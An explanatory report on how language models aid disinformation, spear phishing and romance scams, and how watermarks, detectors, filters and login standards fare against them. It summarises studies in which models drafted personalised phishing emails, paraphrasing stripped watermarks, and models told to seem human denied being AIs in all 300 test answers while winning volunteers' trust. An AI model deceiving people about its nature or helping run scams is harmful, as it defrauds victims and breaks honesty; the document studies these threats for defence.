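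A watermark is a pattern in the model's choice of words, so rewording weakens it. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another model repeatedly rephrase watermarked passages of about 300 words or word fragments, the detection rate fell from 99.3 percent to 9.7 percent, and the quality of the writing dropped only slightly. They also showed that someone who studies enough watermarked text can learn the pattern and add it to their own writing. That person could then write something offensive and make it look like the output of a particular company's model.

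A developer could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and compare suspicious texts with the archive. This method works better on lightly reworded text, but repeated rephrasing still cut its accuracy from 100 percent to below 60 percent. The archive would also contain millions of private conversations. And the method can implicate innocent people. For example, if a teacher asks the model to rephrase an essay that a student wrote unaided, the archive will contain a close match for that essay.

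Open-weight models present a more basic difficulty. A company that runs its own model can watermark every reply, but someone who downloads a model controls how it chooses words. That person can leave out a separate watermarking step, so the developer has to train the pattern into the model's parameters before release (*OpenMarkX*, 2025). The user can then weaken it by training the model further. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) compared three such watermarks after additional training on ordinary web text. At a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, detectors identified 60 to 66 percent of texts with the most durable watermark, and 37 to 39 percent and 17 to 19 percent with the other two. Users may also weaken a watermark unintentionally. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that many people retrain or compress a model after downloading it, and that training it to follow instructions can weaken the pattern in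 its answers while leaving it strong in other text.

Watermarking also works only if all the major developers adopt it, as Sadasivan and colleagues point out, because a propagandist can otherwise use a model that doesn't watermark its text. Even if every developer adopted it now, models that people have already downloaded would still produce text without watermarks. Watermarks are therefore most useful for identifying text from people who aren't trying to hide where it came from.

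### How accurate current detectors are

Most text has no watermark that an outsider can check, so publishers, schools and platforms rely on commercial detectors that look for accidental traces of machine writing. Detectors have improved a great deal, but in a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, seven of them wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average fell to 12 percent. The detectors had relied partly on how predictable the words were, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words.

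The best detectors now rarely flag unaided human writing. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages that well-known writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 4 percent. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme from before ChatGPT. When they counted only its most confident verdicts, it flagged between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of essays. They found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. But each applicant submitted at least five essays, so the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay was higher, averaging 0.8 percent. False positives would also accumulate at a newspaper. If it published 1,000 human-written articles a week, a false-positive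 rate of 0.1 percent would produce about one false accusation a week.

Some detectors wrongly flag human writing much more often. Jabarian and Imas also tested a free detector trained on GPT-2 text, which flagged more than 90 percent of human passages at most settings. *Style as a Confound* (2026), which examined 135,389 pairs of documents before and after professional editing, also found that false-positive rates differed widely between detectors, and that the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. A platform or newspaper that can't afford a good detector may be better off not using one at all.

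Low false-positive rates matter most when machine text is rare. Schnell imagines a detector that catches 95 percent of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 essays are machine-written, the detector flags 95 of those and 495 human essays, so only 16 percent of its flags are correct. If half the essays are machine-written, 95 percent of its flags are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, about nine in ten flags would be correct even if only 1 percent of the essays were machine-written. The best commercial detectors seem to have reached roughly that rate on the kinds of human writing used in these tests.

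Text that someone has edited or disguised is much harder to classify. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 abstracts of academic papers and had a model revise or rewrite them. They then ran the results through software that disguises machine text. Together with Epoch AI's test, their study shows how much the results depend on what the detector receives:

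| Text | Test | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before 2022 | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% |
| Human abstracts from 2013–2015 | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Machine text from a simple request | Epoch AI | 100% | 99% |
| Machine text imitating a particular author | Epoch AI | 90% | 89% |
| Abstracts from 2023–2025 that a model revised | Karr and colleagues | 80% | 49% |
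| Machine rewrites of 2023–2025 abstracts, after disguising software | Karr and colleagues | 3% | 4% |

An author who asks a model to improve the wording of an abstract is therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who has a model write a whole one and then disguises it. This comparison is limited because the request to revise the abstracts allowed more than grammar corrections. Karr and colleagues also did not check whether the disguised versions still made sense, and an article that readers can't follow is of little use to a propagandist even if it evades detection.

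Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram much harder to fool a year earlier. It caught nearly all the longer passages even after a different disguising program had altered them, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. The tests used different programs, detector versions and kinds of text, so they don't show that Pangram got worse. But a detector's success against one disguising program is weak evidence that it will succeed against another. Jabarian and Imas expected this kind of arms race and recommended regular public audits, like the stress tests that regulators give banks.

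Short texts are also harder to classify because they contain less evidence. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram still had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in every category Jabarian and Imas tested, but GPTZero's fell as low as 0.78. Social media posts are often this short, and their informal style varies a lot. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that detectors did better on real automated accounts when their training data included context, such as who a post replied to and how the imitated person usually wrote.

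Context may not be enough if the attacker has a private model. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) took the position of a reasonably capable attacker and generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors did well when the defender knew and could use the attacker's models, as research usually assumes. They did dramatically worse when the attacker had trained a model further and kept it private. Grover had the same weakness in 2019. Commercial detectors can now recognise the ordinary output of other companies' models, but their developers cannot collect examples from a model they have never encountered.

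### Machine origin is not malicious intent

So far, detectors have counted as successful if they could tell whether a machine wrote a text. This does not settle whether the text is false or whether its author meant harm. A perfect detector of machine text would flag an accurate summary of a company's results that a model wrote for a news agency, and would clear a lie that a propagandist typed by hand. Zellers and colleagues saw this problem with Grover, which relied on an article's style and did not check its claims against evidence. They suggested that later detectors also use knowledge of the world.

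A model can search for sources that contradict an article's claims whether a person or a machine wrote the article. This works less well when nobody else has covered the event, because the model has nothing to compare the report with.

Provenance still matters when a publisher has misrepresented it. If a website presents an eyewitness report by a named correspondent, and a model invented both, evidence of machine authorship exposes the deception. Provenance also matters when a rule requires human writing, but most settings have no such rule, and people increasingly write with models even where one exists. Isley and colleagues estimate that 56 percent of all applicants to the master's programme in 2025, and 69 percent of international applicants, submitted at least one essay that was mainly machine-written, although each had signed a statement that they had not used AI. These applicants broke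 a rule, but their use of AI does not suggest that they were spreading propaganda. A platform that hid machine-written text would probably affect people writing in a second language more than most.

As honest people use language models more, even a perfect detector of machine text becomes less useful for finding deception. Suppose that a website receives 10,000 articles, and that 100 of them are deliberate deceptions, all written by machines. If machines also wrote 2 percent of the honest articles, the detector flags 298 articles, and about a third of them are deceptions. If machines wrote 56 percent of the honest articles, it flags 5,644, and fewer than 2 percent are deceptions. Once everyone writes with a model, it flags all 10,000, which gives the website no information about which ones are deceptive.

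## Personalised phishing emails

Defenders have better prospects against phishing than against machine-written news, because a filter can look for signs of attempted theft whether a person or a model wrote the email. Even an attacker who hides a message's origin still has to get the reader to do something.

### Attack and defence in one study

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured what models do for both sides. They recruited 101 people through universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They did not mention phishing, or that they would record who clicked. Each participant received one of four kinds of email:

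| Kind of email | How the researchers produced it | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | Adapted a generic spam message about a research workshop | 12% |
| Human expert | Wrote one invitation to join research projects and sent it to the whole group | 54% |
| Fully automated | Had models research each person and write an individual email | 54% |
| Automated with human help | Did the same, but corrected the profile or text where needed | 56% |

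The automated system used models from 2024. GPT-4o searched the web for each participant, usually read two to five sources, and compiled a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile, such as an invitation to collaborate on a subject close to the recipient's latest paper. 88 percent of the profiles were accurate and useful, and 4 percent described the wrong person. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target, while the automated version cost about four cents per target.

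With about 25 people in each group, a click rate of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 71 percent. Even the low end is above the rate for ordinary phishing, so the experiment is good evidence that automated personalisation works. It is much weaker evidence that models match human experts, because the experts wrote one email for everybody instead of researching each target. A formatting error also stretched the link across much of the text in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

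### Clicks in real workplaces

A much larger trial found lower click rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing training. Their system started with only an email address, read the first five search results and used models that an attacker could run privately. The click rate was 3.9 percent for generic emails, 10.0 percent for emails personalised by the models and 24.2 percent for emails personalised by hand. Personalising an email with the models cost about three cents.

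Differences between the two studies probably explain much of the gap. Participants in the smaller one had signed up to receive emails and had told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to find online. They also clicked on generic emails about three times as often as the university staff and students in the larger one. Czybik and colleagues imitated an attacker who makes little effort, and they call their result a conservative lower bound. For a mass attack on strangers, 10 percent seems the better estimate. People in this trial were still more than twice as good as models at personalising an email, but they cannot do it for thousands of targets at three cents each.

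*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on model-written phishing, cites a Microsoft article for click rates of up to 54 percent in AI-enabled phishing operations and roughly 12 percent in traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues found exactly these percentages in their experiment, so the Microsoft figures may come from the same 101 people and should not count as independent confirmation.

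A click is also only the first step in a phishing attack. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) summarises an 11-month trial in which Bethany and colleagues targeted about 9,000 staff with emails that imitated messages from inside their organisation. Nearly 10 percent of recipients gave away their login details, and model-written emails worked as well as human-written ones. Emails that drew on internal information succeeded 9.76 percent of the time, compared with 0.21 percent for those that relied on external information. An outsider usually lacks internal information until they have broken into a first account, which is a good reason to protect every account, not just the important ones.

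In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails written by a language model. The emails used four levels of information about the participants, from the name of their workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28 percent with each level, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Participants who did not want to click were less likely to report the more personalised emails and more likely to delete them. This could hurt defenders, since a security team can warn others about an email only if somebody reports it. The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so their answers do not predict how often they would click at work.

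Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, used language models to write emails based on public Instagram posts and asked 70 people to rate how suspicious they looked on a five-point scale. The model-written emails averaged 2.75, slightly below the harmless emails shown alongside them (3.11) and well below real phishing emails (4.44). However, most of the names and organisations in the model-written emails were invented, with only one or two details taken from the target's posts. The raters were not the targets, so they could not spot an invented friend or employer as a target often could. Francia and colleagues found that such mistakes expose the fraud.

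It is hard to tell from statistics on real attacks how much models have contributed. According to Heiding and colleagues, phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to about 300,000 in 2023, but that period began more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Chen and colleagues cite an FBI figure for 2025 of more than $10.3 million in reported losses from phishing that involved language models. This is probably a large undercount, because victims seldom know how a criminal wrote an email.

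### How far to trust the detection rate

In the defensive half of their study, Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how likely each of 381 emails was to be suspicious. They counted a score of 50 percent or more as a flag. The model flagged 97.25 percent of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, breaks this down by type of email. Claude caught every phishing email that a model or a human expert had written for the study. Its only misses were ten of the 53 everyday phishing emails from public collections, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect. GPT-4o did far worse, catching 15 percent of the emails that the automated system had written for the participants and wrongly flagging two of the 18 legitimate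 ones. At that time, whether a defender could detect personalised phishing with a language model depended heavily on which one they used.

Models wrote 301 of the 363 phishing emails from the same template of instructions, so the 97.25 percent is mainly a detection rate for one style of attack. When Claude explained its suspicions, it often mentioned the sender's address or other sender details. An attacker who writes from a colleague's hijacked account would remove that clue.

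The false-positive rate is even less certain, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. If the true rate were 15 percent, the chance of making no errors on those 18 would be 0.85^18, or about 5 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, the test rules out only false-positive rates above about 15 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 percent would have required about 3,000 legitimate emails without an error. The researchers acknowledge that the mix of emails limits their claims and recommend tests on more balanced collections.

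Even 0.1 percent may be too high for email, where personalised attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives a million emails, of which 100 are personalised attacks, and its detector catches 97 percent of attacks:

| False-positive rate | Real attacks flagged | Harmless emails flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 97 | about 150,000 | less than 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 97 | about 1,000 | 9% |
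| 0.01% | 97 | about 100 | 49% |

In the study's own collection, 95 percent of the emails were phishing, so even a careless detector's flags would mostly have been correct.

The harm from a thousand false alarms depends on what the company does with the flagged emails. Deleting a thousand real messages could lose the company customers. Adding a warning to them does less damage, but people who see ten false warnings for each correct one may stop reading the warnings. A company can also run its detector on fewer emails. If it checks only emails that come from new senders and contain a request, and 50,000 of the million meet both conditions, a 0.1 percent false-positive rate produces about 50 false alarms. But the detector would then miss attacks sent from the hijacked accounts of people the company already knows.

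### How detectors fail

Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on human-written and model-written emails. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 means perfect classification and 0 no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on the model-written emails. The detector that scored best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on model-written phishing. The other detector, from industry, improved slightly, from 0.22 to 0.27.

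Chen and colleagues warn that these results do not show that model-written phishing is uniformly harder to detect. The collections differed in more than authorship, so some detectors may have struggled with unfamiliar subjects or formats. In a more controlled comparison, the researchers kept the instructions the same and changed only the model that wrote the emails. One detector caught 7.4 percent of the phishing written by a DeepSeek model, while another caught 87.8 percent. An attack's success can therefore depend on which model the attacker happens to use and which detector the defender happens to run. A defender could reduce that risk by running several different detectors, but their false alarms would add up.

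The emails that detectors missed also tended to be less direct. Chen and colleagues compared the best academic detector with the best industrial one and found that the phishing emails missed only by the industrial detector were less urgent and contained fewer requests to log in or submit information. Attackers can make an email look more innocent by asking for less, but they then have more work to do after the reader replies or clicks.

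A detector's instructions can matter as much as the model. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models as email assistants that decide by themselves whether to follow a link. Each model was tested with ten sets of standing instructions, which an operator writes and users normally never see. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1 percent of phishing emails when its instructions put security first, but 97 percent when they put efficiency first. A company that tells its assistant to be quick and helpful could therefore disable its own defence without noticing.

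Litvak's best instructions caught 93.7 percent of phishing with a false-positive rate of 3.8 percent, which would mean about 38,000 false alarms in the company with a million emails. These instructions relied heavily on whether the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, matched the domain of the link. The two nearly always matched in the legitimate emails Litvak generated for the test, but real companies constantly send links to other firms' documents and meeting tools. An attacker can also register one domain and use it for both the sender and the link. Against such emails, the detection rate fell by up to half. Of the explanations Litvak analysed from models that had let these emails through, 98 percent treated the match as a sign of legitimacy.

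More intelligence alone would not have prevented that mistake, because the models followed their instructions correctly but lacked the information they needed. Litvak recommends connecting them to outside sources, such as records of domain registration dates. A supposed bank website whose domain was registered two days ago is suspicious, however well written the email is.

### The economics of phishing

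Heiding and colleagues also estimated whether phishing pays better than an ordinary job. Their model can be written as:

*Profit per hour = (m × p × q − C) / t − w*

Here *m* is the money from a successful attack, *p* the chance that the target clicks, *q* the chance that a click leads to money, *C* the cost of sending an email and running the model, *t* the hours of human work per email, and *w* the hourly wage the attacker gives up. They set *m* at $136, from an industry estimate. They found no credible figures for *q*, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, which have a median of 2.35 percent and range from 0.6 to 7.9 percent.

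On the middle assumption, a fully automated email earns $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or about $1.72, and costs five cents. The researchers allow one minute of human work for each, so an attacker sends 60 an hour and makes about $100 before subtracting the wage. With a Russian wage of $5.47, the results are:

| Profit per hour | Ordinary phishing | Human expert | Fully automated | Automated with human help |
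|---|---|---|---|---|
| If 0.6% of clicks pay | −$5.10 | −$4.60 | $17.90 | $4.50 |
| If 2.35% pay | −$4.00 | −$2.00 | $94.80 | $36.50 |
| If 7.9% pay | −$0.60 | $6.10 | $338.60 | $137.90 |

In the last row, automation multiplies the expert's profit by about 55, close to the paper's headline estimate of up to fiftyfold. Almost all of the gain comes from saving time, since an expert's email earns about as much as an automated one but takes 30 minutes to prepare. Adding human help to the automation lowers the profit, because the extra clicks earn less than the extra minutes cost.

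The researchers estimate that building the system also costs $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's work. An attacker would recover this after about 10,200 emails on the middle assumption. Criminals who buy or share a finished system would recover their costs sooner.

Several of these numbers probably make the attack look more profitable than it is. A person who clicks on a restaurant's advertisement wants a meal, so legitimate sales may be a poor guide to fraud. The researchers point out that the calculation also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. The click rate comes from the small university experiment. If it is 10 percent, as in the trial by Czybik and colleagues, automation is still profitable, but the attacker's profit falls from about $95 to about $11 an hour, and it takes about 90,000 emails to recover the cost of the system.

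In 2024, Heiding and colleagues concluded that language models raise attackers' incentives far more than they benefit defenders. Their calculation leaves out the detector they had just tested. On the middle assumption, an automated email costs about 14 cents including labour and earns $1.72 if it arrives, so the attack would become unprofitable if email providers' filters blocked about 92 percent of these messages. Claude's 97.25 percent detection rate would be enough. If 7.9 percent of clicks led to money, the filter would have to block about 97.6 percent, slightly more than Claude's rate. The expert's emails lose money on the middle assumption even without a filter. Models have therefore made a good filter necessary, whereas attackers' labour costs used to be enough to make these attacks unprofitable, and a higher volume of attacks makes filtering harder.

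The stronger argument for their view is that defenders are often slower to adopt new tools and have to pay for every email they screen. In the 2026 version, Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs between $3 and $9 and that most models would probably prevent more loss than they cost to run. Whether they do depends on how common attacks are. Screening the million emails in the earlier example would cost at least $3,000 and stop 97 attacks, which on the middle assumption would have earned the attackers only about $170 in total. The screening pays for itself if attacks are far more common or if one of them would have led to an expensive break-in. Smaller detectors could also cut the cost. Eskandarian and colleagues built one that runs 80 to 95 percent faster than the larger models they compared it with and is only slightly less accurate.

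This arithmetic doesn't restrain an attacker who isn't after money. In 2016, a spear phishing email gave intruders access to the messages of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A government that wants access to one person's mailbox can afford to lose money on every email, and can have people improve the most important ones.

### What has to happen after a click

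An attacker gains nothing from a phishing email until the target logs in through a false link, opens a harmful file, sends information or makes a payment. Malloy and Tegawende (2026) note in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* that a click often fails to compromise a computer, because other security tools check links and prevent automatic downloads. These defences are especially valuable if training cannot teach people to resist phishing. Litvak cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which anti-phishing training did not reduce clicks by a statistically significant amount.

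Sender authentication acts before anyone reads the email. A standard called SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and another, DKIM, lets those servers add a digital signature to each message. The recipient's mail service checks both the list and the signature. A third standard, DMARC, lets the owner ask mail services to reject messages that use its domain but fail these checks. A fraudulent email with a bank's exact address in the sender line will then fail, whatever its content.

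These checks confirm which domain sent a message, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. A fraudster can pass every check by registering a domain that resembles the bank's or by taking over a real account. Authentication still forces the attacker to use an address that the recipient or a filter may recognise as wrong. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the sender was the most common reason participants gave for being suspicious.

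Phishing-resistant login protects people who have already clicked. The usual forms are passkeys, stored on a phone or computer, and small physical security keys. They work as follows:

1. When a user registers with a website, the device creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public one.
2. At each login, the website sends a new random number, and the device signs it with the private key.
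3. The device uses that key only for the web address where the user registered.

If the user lands on a perfect copy of the website at another address, the device has no key for that address and produces nothing the attacker could use on the real site. Passwords and six-digit codes sent to a phone don't protect the user in this way, because the victim can type them into the fake page and the attacker can enter them on the real site within seconds.

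The protection has gaps. Many websites keep a password as a backup, so an attacker can ask for that instead, or persuade a help desk to reset the account. Attackers can also use malicious software to take over a session after the user has logged in. BIFOLD, the research institute where some of Czybik's team work, therefore recommends stricter containment measures, because it assumes that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts. For example, an ordinary employee's account should not give access to all of the company's files.

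Neither authentication nor secure login stops an employee from making a payment willingly. An email from a supplier's hijacked account might ask a clerk to send the next payment to a new bank account, and it would come from the right domain and contain no link. Francia and colleagues cite FBI reports in which this kind of fraud, called business email compromise, caused the highest median losses. The best protection is for the clerk to phone the supplier on a number already on file, or for the company to require a second person's approval before changing the bank details. A language model with access to past invoices could help by flagging the changed account number, but someone would still have to phone the supplier.

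## Romance scams and cloned voices

A romance scammer may write to the same person for months before mentioning money, whereas a phishing email has to work within minutes. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied a highly organised form of romance scam that they call romance-baiting. A scammer first contacts many strangers, often with a text that seems meant for somebody else, and drops those who have little money or seem sceptical. Over the following weeks, the scammer builds a friendship or romance with the rest. A senior colleague then takes over and persuades the victim to invest in cryptocurrency on a fake trading website, which displays false profits and may pay out small sums at first.

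Americans reported $929 million in losses to romance and similar confidence scams in 2025, 38 percent more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which scammers sometimes begin on dating apps, cost another $7.2 billion. AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out that much fraud goes unreported, so the true totals are probably much higher.

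It is harder to say how much of this involved AI. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints of all kinds that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Romance and confidence scams accounted for only $19 million of that, or about 2 percent of all reported losses to such scams. As with phishing, this is probably a large undercount, and the FBI says that many victims do not realise how much scammers use AI. The FBI has no comparable count for earlier years, so these figures can't show a trend.

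### What models do for the scammers

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five scam victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most of the 115 junior workers were trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to write to strangers. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff and found that 87 percent of them handled the first two stages, which consist mostly of scripted text conversations that a language model could take over. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate messages, make them sound more educated or affectionate, and draft replies from a victim's chat history. A few operations were also testing systems that let one worker write to several victims at once.

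Nobody described a model that ran a whole relationship by itself. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model. That advantage shrinks as model prices fall, and police raids on the compounds make a workforce that needs no buildings more attractive. Humans will probably keep handling the last stage, taking the money, for longer, because gangs trust only their best people with it. Automation could greatly increase the number of relationships a gang can maintain, but the gang would still need enough skilled people for that last stage.

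### A week of texting with a model

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could win a stranger's trust. They asked volunteers to text two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was really a system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It waited before replying, made small typing errors, went offline at night and got back in touch after long silences. The other was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

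The volunteers trusted the model more than the human partners. The difference in overall trust, an average of several questionnaires, had a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand if people trusted both partners equally. The model did especially well on emotional trust, but its lead on reliability was not statistically significant. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 percent (about four).

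Those numbers are small enough for chance to matter. If the four people who obeyed the human partner also obeyed the model, then six obeyed only the model and nobody obeyed only the human. A standard test for paired data then gives a p-value of 0.03. If the two groups did not overlap, the p-value is 0.18. The partners also recommended different apps, with the model suggesting one for productivity and the people suggesting a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app.

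Installing a free app is also much easier than sending a stranger your savings. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying on the first day. The human partners had neither a scammer's experience nor a trafficked worker's fear of punishment. The experiment is good evidence that a model can keep up a convincing friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it would take more money than a professional scammer.

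Some volunteers suspected a machine. One asked directly and believed the model's reply that it was typing between work projects. The researchers later put five versions of this question to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 20 times each. All three models had instructions to appear human, and none of their 300 answers revealed that they were AIs. Honest answers would expose a fully automated scam, but they would not stop a worker who copies replies from ChatGPT into WhatsApp.

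### Were these the wrong filters?

Gressel and colleagues also tested three filters that developers use to screen text for harmful content. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each lasting a week with 30 to 50 messages a day, and 250 conversations of each of three other kinds. They counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

| Conversations | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
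|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online-shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers report a detection rate of 0.0 percent for romance-baiting because every flag was for the wrong reason. For example, OpenAI's filter classified a fond joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. A filter that misreads one message in 1,300 will flag roughly 19 percent of conversations that are about 280 messages long, so the 18.8 percent flag rate may reflect little more than the conversations' length.

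The two filters that also missed the tax and shopping scams look mainly for abusive language, which a romance scammer has good reason to avoid. Llama Guard covers some crimes and did well on scams that contain threats or strange payments. The romance conversations contained neither, because they stopped before anyone asked for money. The test is therefore a good reason not to rely on these filters, but it doesn't show whether a model could detect the scam by following the relationship.

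The developer of the scammer's model could also check each account for suspicious patterns that single messages would not reveal, such as declarations of love to 30 people a day under several names. A gang could avoid this check by spreading the work over many accounts or running an open-weight model.

### Detectors that follow a relationship

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a scam detector for whole conversations. Every few messages, a language model updates a summary of who the stranger claims to be, whether their story has changed, and any warning signs, such as secrecy, urgency or a request to switch to another app. Another step uses the summary to decide whether the conversation is turning into a scam.

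In a test on 83 real conversations between a researcher and romance fraudsters, the detector flagged all of them, half within about six messages, although the typical conversation ran to 469. When it judged each message separately, it caught only 7.1 percent. A simpler classifier that saw only the last six messages caught 48.2 percent. This is strong evidence that the filters failed largely because of the choice of tool. It also casts doubt on the idea that intent becomes visible only after weeks, since real fraudsters often follow familiar scripts from the start.

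But after six messages, the detector has little evidence except that a stranger is attentive and claims to have an impressive job. The fraudsters in this collection posed as military officers, doctors, oil workers and celebrities. To be useful on a dating app, a detector must tell them apart from sincere people who are also attentive and may really be doctors, and the test did not measure whether it can. The detector wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of 150 everyday conversations and 6.6 percent of 76 harmless ones written to resemble the start of a scam. Those 76 included genuine wrong-number messages, job offers and bank alerts, but the categories did not include genuine online courtship.

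As with phishing, if scams are rare, most warnings would be false alarms even at the lower rate. If one conversation in 1,000 were a scam, a detector that caught every scam would still be correct in fewer than 4 percent of its warnings.

Other tests show that performance varies widely between models. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) had five models follow invented conversations about renting a home and decide after each stage whether the renter should continue, check something, be careful or stop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 96.3 percent of the scams, always before the scammer's main request, and in 1.7 percent of the honest cases. GPT-4o, an older model, intervened in 55.4 percent of the scams and 20 percent of the honest cases. The scammers' messages were fixed in advance, so the scammers never tried to talk the renter out of the model's advice, which a real scammer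 would do.

Models seem to be worse at judging which moment in a scam is the most dangerous. For *PreScam* (2026), Sun, Ma and colleagues reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. They asked several models whether the scammer's next message would begin the final stage, such as a demand for payment. Without special training, the models had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.70. A simple formula that only counted the exchanges so far reached 0.78, and a much smaller model trained on the task reached 0.83. Most of the untrained models were cheap or fairly old, so current ones may do better. If they don't, a warning system can't time its one strong warning correctly.

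Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, made an early attempt to bring such warnings into a messaging app. Their chatbot for LINE, an app popular in Taiwan, reads the messages a user gives it, names the stage of the scam and offers advice. In a test on 152 excerpts from Reddit, it correctly identified only 8 of 28 first requests for money, but it classified the other 20 as later requests for money, so a user would still have received a warning. Because all the excerpts came from scams, the test does not measure how often the chatbot would alarm people without cause. The researchers also did not test whether its advice stops anyone from paying.

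### Who reads the messages

Even a good detector can't catch a scam in a conversation it never sees. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers move promising targets to encrypted apps early on, supposedly for privacy. The dating site where the two met can't see the messages that follow, and if the new app uses end-to-end encryption, the company that runs it can't read them either.

The victim's phone can check encrypted messages for signs of a scam, because it has to decrypt them to display them. In 2025, Google added scam warnings to its own messaging app for Android, using a model that runs on the phone. Running the model there keeps the conversation off Google's servers, but the warnings don't protect the victim once the scammer moves the conversation to WhatsApp. A warning system that covered every app would have to read whatever appears on the screen.

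Monitoring private conversations for fraud would be a serious intrusion. Adnan and colleagues note that these conversations can contain family details, finances and emotional confessions, and that a company that promises to delete them may later change its policy. The other person in the conversation, who is usually honest, has not agreed to the monitoring. A jealous partner could misuse the summaries, and a government could ask that the same software look for something other than fraud.

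Running the model on the phone removes some of these risks but may weaken detection. In the rental test, only the two smallest models might fit on a phone. One never intervened, and the other intervened more often in honest cases (31.7 percent) than in scams (24.2 percent). Adnan and colleagues used a model with 671 billion parameters, which needs a powerful server. A model with 72 billion, still far too large for a phone, caught 98.8 percent of the romance scams but needed about 15 messages on average instead of nine. For now, people often have to choose between better protection and keeping their messages private, though this may change as small models improve.

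A user who is unsure about a conversation can paste it into a chatbot, as many people already do with suspicious messages. This avoids most of the intrusion because the user chooses to share it. But the people who most need help are often the least suspicious. The FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78 percent of them did not know they were being scammed.

### Stopping the money

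Those calls are some of the best evidence that a warning can work even late in a scam. The FBI estimates that the calls saved victims $226 million in 2025, or about $60,000 each. Agents stopped one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. The estimate depends on guesses about what people would otherwise have sent, but the calls have a clear advantage over an app because a real investigator can talk to the victim and answer questions. Scammers have learned to exploit this approach too. In 2025, the FBI received 10,516 complaints about people who offered to recover money lost in cryptocurrency scams, some of whom had posed as government officials.

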